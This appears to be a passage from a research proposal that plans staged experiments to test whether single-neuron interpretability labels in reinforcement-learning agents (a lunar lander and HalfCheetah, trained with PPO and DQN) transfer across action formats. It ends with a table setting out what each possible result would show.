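Running the experiments in stages can avoid most of the computation. The first stage needs only 30 lander agents with discrete actions, which are enough to test whether the labels beat the controls in the setting where they were found. If they don't, the laboratory can stop, because there is nothing to transfer. If they do, the next stage is to train new output layers on the same 30 agents, which still takes little computation. Retraining the agents, adding wind and testing on HalfCheetah are worthwhile only after that.

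A more serious objection is that the lander is a toy problem, and its leg sensors already supply the concepts in some of its best labels. Good results there wouldn't show that labels transfer in a robot that learns from camera images. Bad results would be more informative, because small networks and simple concepts favour single-neuron labels most. HalfCheetah extends the test only a little. Repeating the test with wider layers would show whether success depends on having 64 neurons per layer.

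Most laboratories could not follow the same plan for larger policies, because it requires training thirty seeds per format. The backbone that Yi and colleagues used has almost three billion weights, and each policy trained for 150,000 steps on eight data-centre processors. A laboratory could still run the frozen-layer experiment on one such policy, but the result would apply only to that policy, however many trials it included.

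Finally, the published labels come from DQN agents, whereas this programme uses PPO throughout. Training thirty DQN agents with a single menu of the six engine combinations would test whether this matters. If labels worked in those agents but not in the PPO agents with menus, the training method would be the cause, and we would learn little about the original claim by comparing action formats among PPO agents.

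### What each result would mean

Comparing the three formats can show why a label fails. If agents with fine bins behave like agents with real-valued throttles and unlike agents with menus, the cause is the coarseness of the settings. If they behave like agents with menus instead, the cause is having to choose from a list. The last column applies only to the format or environment tested.

| Result | What it would show | Do labels transfer? |
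|---|---|---|
| Predictions beat every control in both settings, and the drop stays within the agreed margin | the label describes the neuron and helps to predict the action in both | yes |
| The same, but only with frozen hidden layers | the label is reliable for one network, and retraining produces different neurons | only within that network |
| The neuron still matches its label, but crossing the boundary matters no more than an equally large change elsewhere | the boundary was important only for the first format | the match does, the prediction doesn't |
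| The neuron's push reverses | the neuron has a different role in the new setting | no |
| Predictions come true, but restoring the neuron changes nothing | other neurons carry the effect | the prediction does, the explanation doesn't |
| Labels vary as much between seeds as between formats | the labels depend on the training run | no, but the format isn't to blame |
| A second agent predicts the action equally well | the label adds nothing to knowledge of the task | not as a useful prediction |
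| Random hidden layers do equally well | the labels reflect the inputs | no evidence of learned concepts |
| Labels fail the controls in the first setting | the original explanation was wrong or too weak | nothing to transfer |
| The interval for the drop includes both zero and more than the agreed margin | the study was too small | undecided |
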